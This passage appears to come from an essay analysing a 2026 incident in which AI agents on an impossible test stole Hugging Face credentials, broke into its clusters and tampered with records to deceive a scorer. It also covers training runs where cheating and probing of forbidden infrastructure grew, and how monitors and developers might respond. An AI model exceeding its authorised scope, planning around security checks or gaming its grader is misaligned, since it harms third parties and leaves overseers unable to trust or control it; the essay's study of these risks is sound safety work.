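Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

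Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part after recognising malicious activity, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent proposed emailing a researcher from a hacked account to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering. It objected to the email in the middle of a break-in, even though it was apparently the same agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

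A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. The agents often planned ways around automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly reasoned about hiding from people. When agents tampered with records, the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the scorer.

In work published in June 2026, the month before the attack, Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will misunderstand their instructions disastrously, because language models already show good moral understanding. Thorstad's example is GPT-4o, which refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cure for cancer. But the agents in the July attack understood the limits of their task well enough to state them, and most exceeded them anyway. A model's answer to a moral question is therefore weak evidence of what it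 will do when it must complete an impossible task to get a high score.

### Two readings of the case

On one reading, the case is weak evidence about AI takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, wrote to one another about that goal at length, and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. Such a large change suggests that the behaviour comes more from the situation than from a fixed aim.

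That result is encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI reports the drop but not the starting rate. If half of the runs had attacked infrastructure before, a hundredfold drop would still leave one in 200 doing so.

On the other reading, agents that take credentials and persist in order to finish a task are already the danger. Hugging Face lost control of several clusters to agents that were mostly looking for information about a scorer, and the stolen credentials gave them the same access they would have given agents trying to take over the world. Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking supports this reading because it includes power sought only as a means, like the extra computers in the electricity-grid example.

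The training records make this reading more worrying. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the main model. It also found that in one of those runs, the model increasingly probed infrastructure that was out of bounds, which sometimes earned a reward. The agents' conduct in July therefore resembled behavior that had already appeared in training, though the impossible tasks and the message board made it much worse.

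Actions that reflect reward hacking rather than power-seeking may still be harmful. If training rewards a model for high scores rather than for helping people, controlling the grader, the logs and the people who could intervene would each help the model keep its score high.

The Hugging Face case supports the first steps of that argument. Agents tried to control the scorer and the records it might read, and they broke into another company in the process. The case does not show that they would have kept going once their scores were safe, or that they would have tried to disempower people. The second reading therefore seems right about the present danger, but the case provides little evidence either way about the chance of a takeover.

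### Does a monitor need to know the motive?

Deciding whether to stop an agent does not require knowing its motive. Motive matters to that decision only if it changes the odds that the alert is correct, the harm the agent could do, or the harm a mistaken stop would do. A stolen credential gives an agent the same access whether it wants power or a test score. Waiting to establish a motive would also take too long, since Wijk and colleagues needed six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits to reach answers they still call preliminary.

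Motive matters more when deciding what to do next. If an outsider planted instructions in a web page, the defender needs to find every other agent that has read the page. If the agent acted only because it lacked working access, its operator can supply the access or withdraw the task. If the agent was reward hacking, the response is to check other runs of the same task and correct the scoring. Evidence of a lasting aim would be the most serious, because every copy of the model might share that aim, including copies doing unrelated work and any that the company uses as monitors.

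The developer also has to decide whether to train the model on what the monitor finds, for example by penalising every unauthorised login. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that power-seeking often produces useful results that training rewards, so punishing only the cases that people notice could teach a model to seek power discreetly or where nobody is watching closely. A developer that trains on its monitor's alerts therefore needs a separate check that the model did not see in training. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a fall in alerts means that the model has stopped taking credentials or has learned to take them unnoticed.
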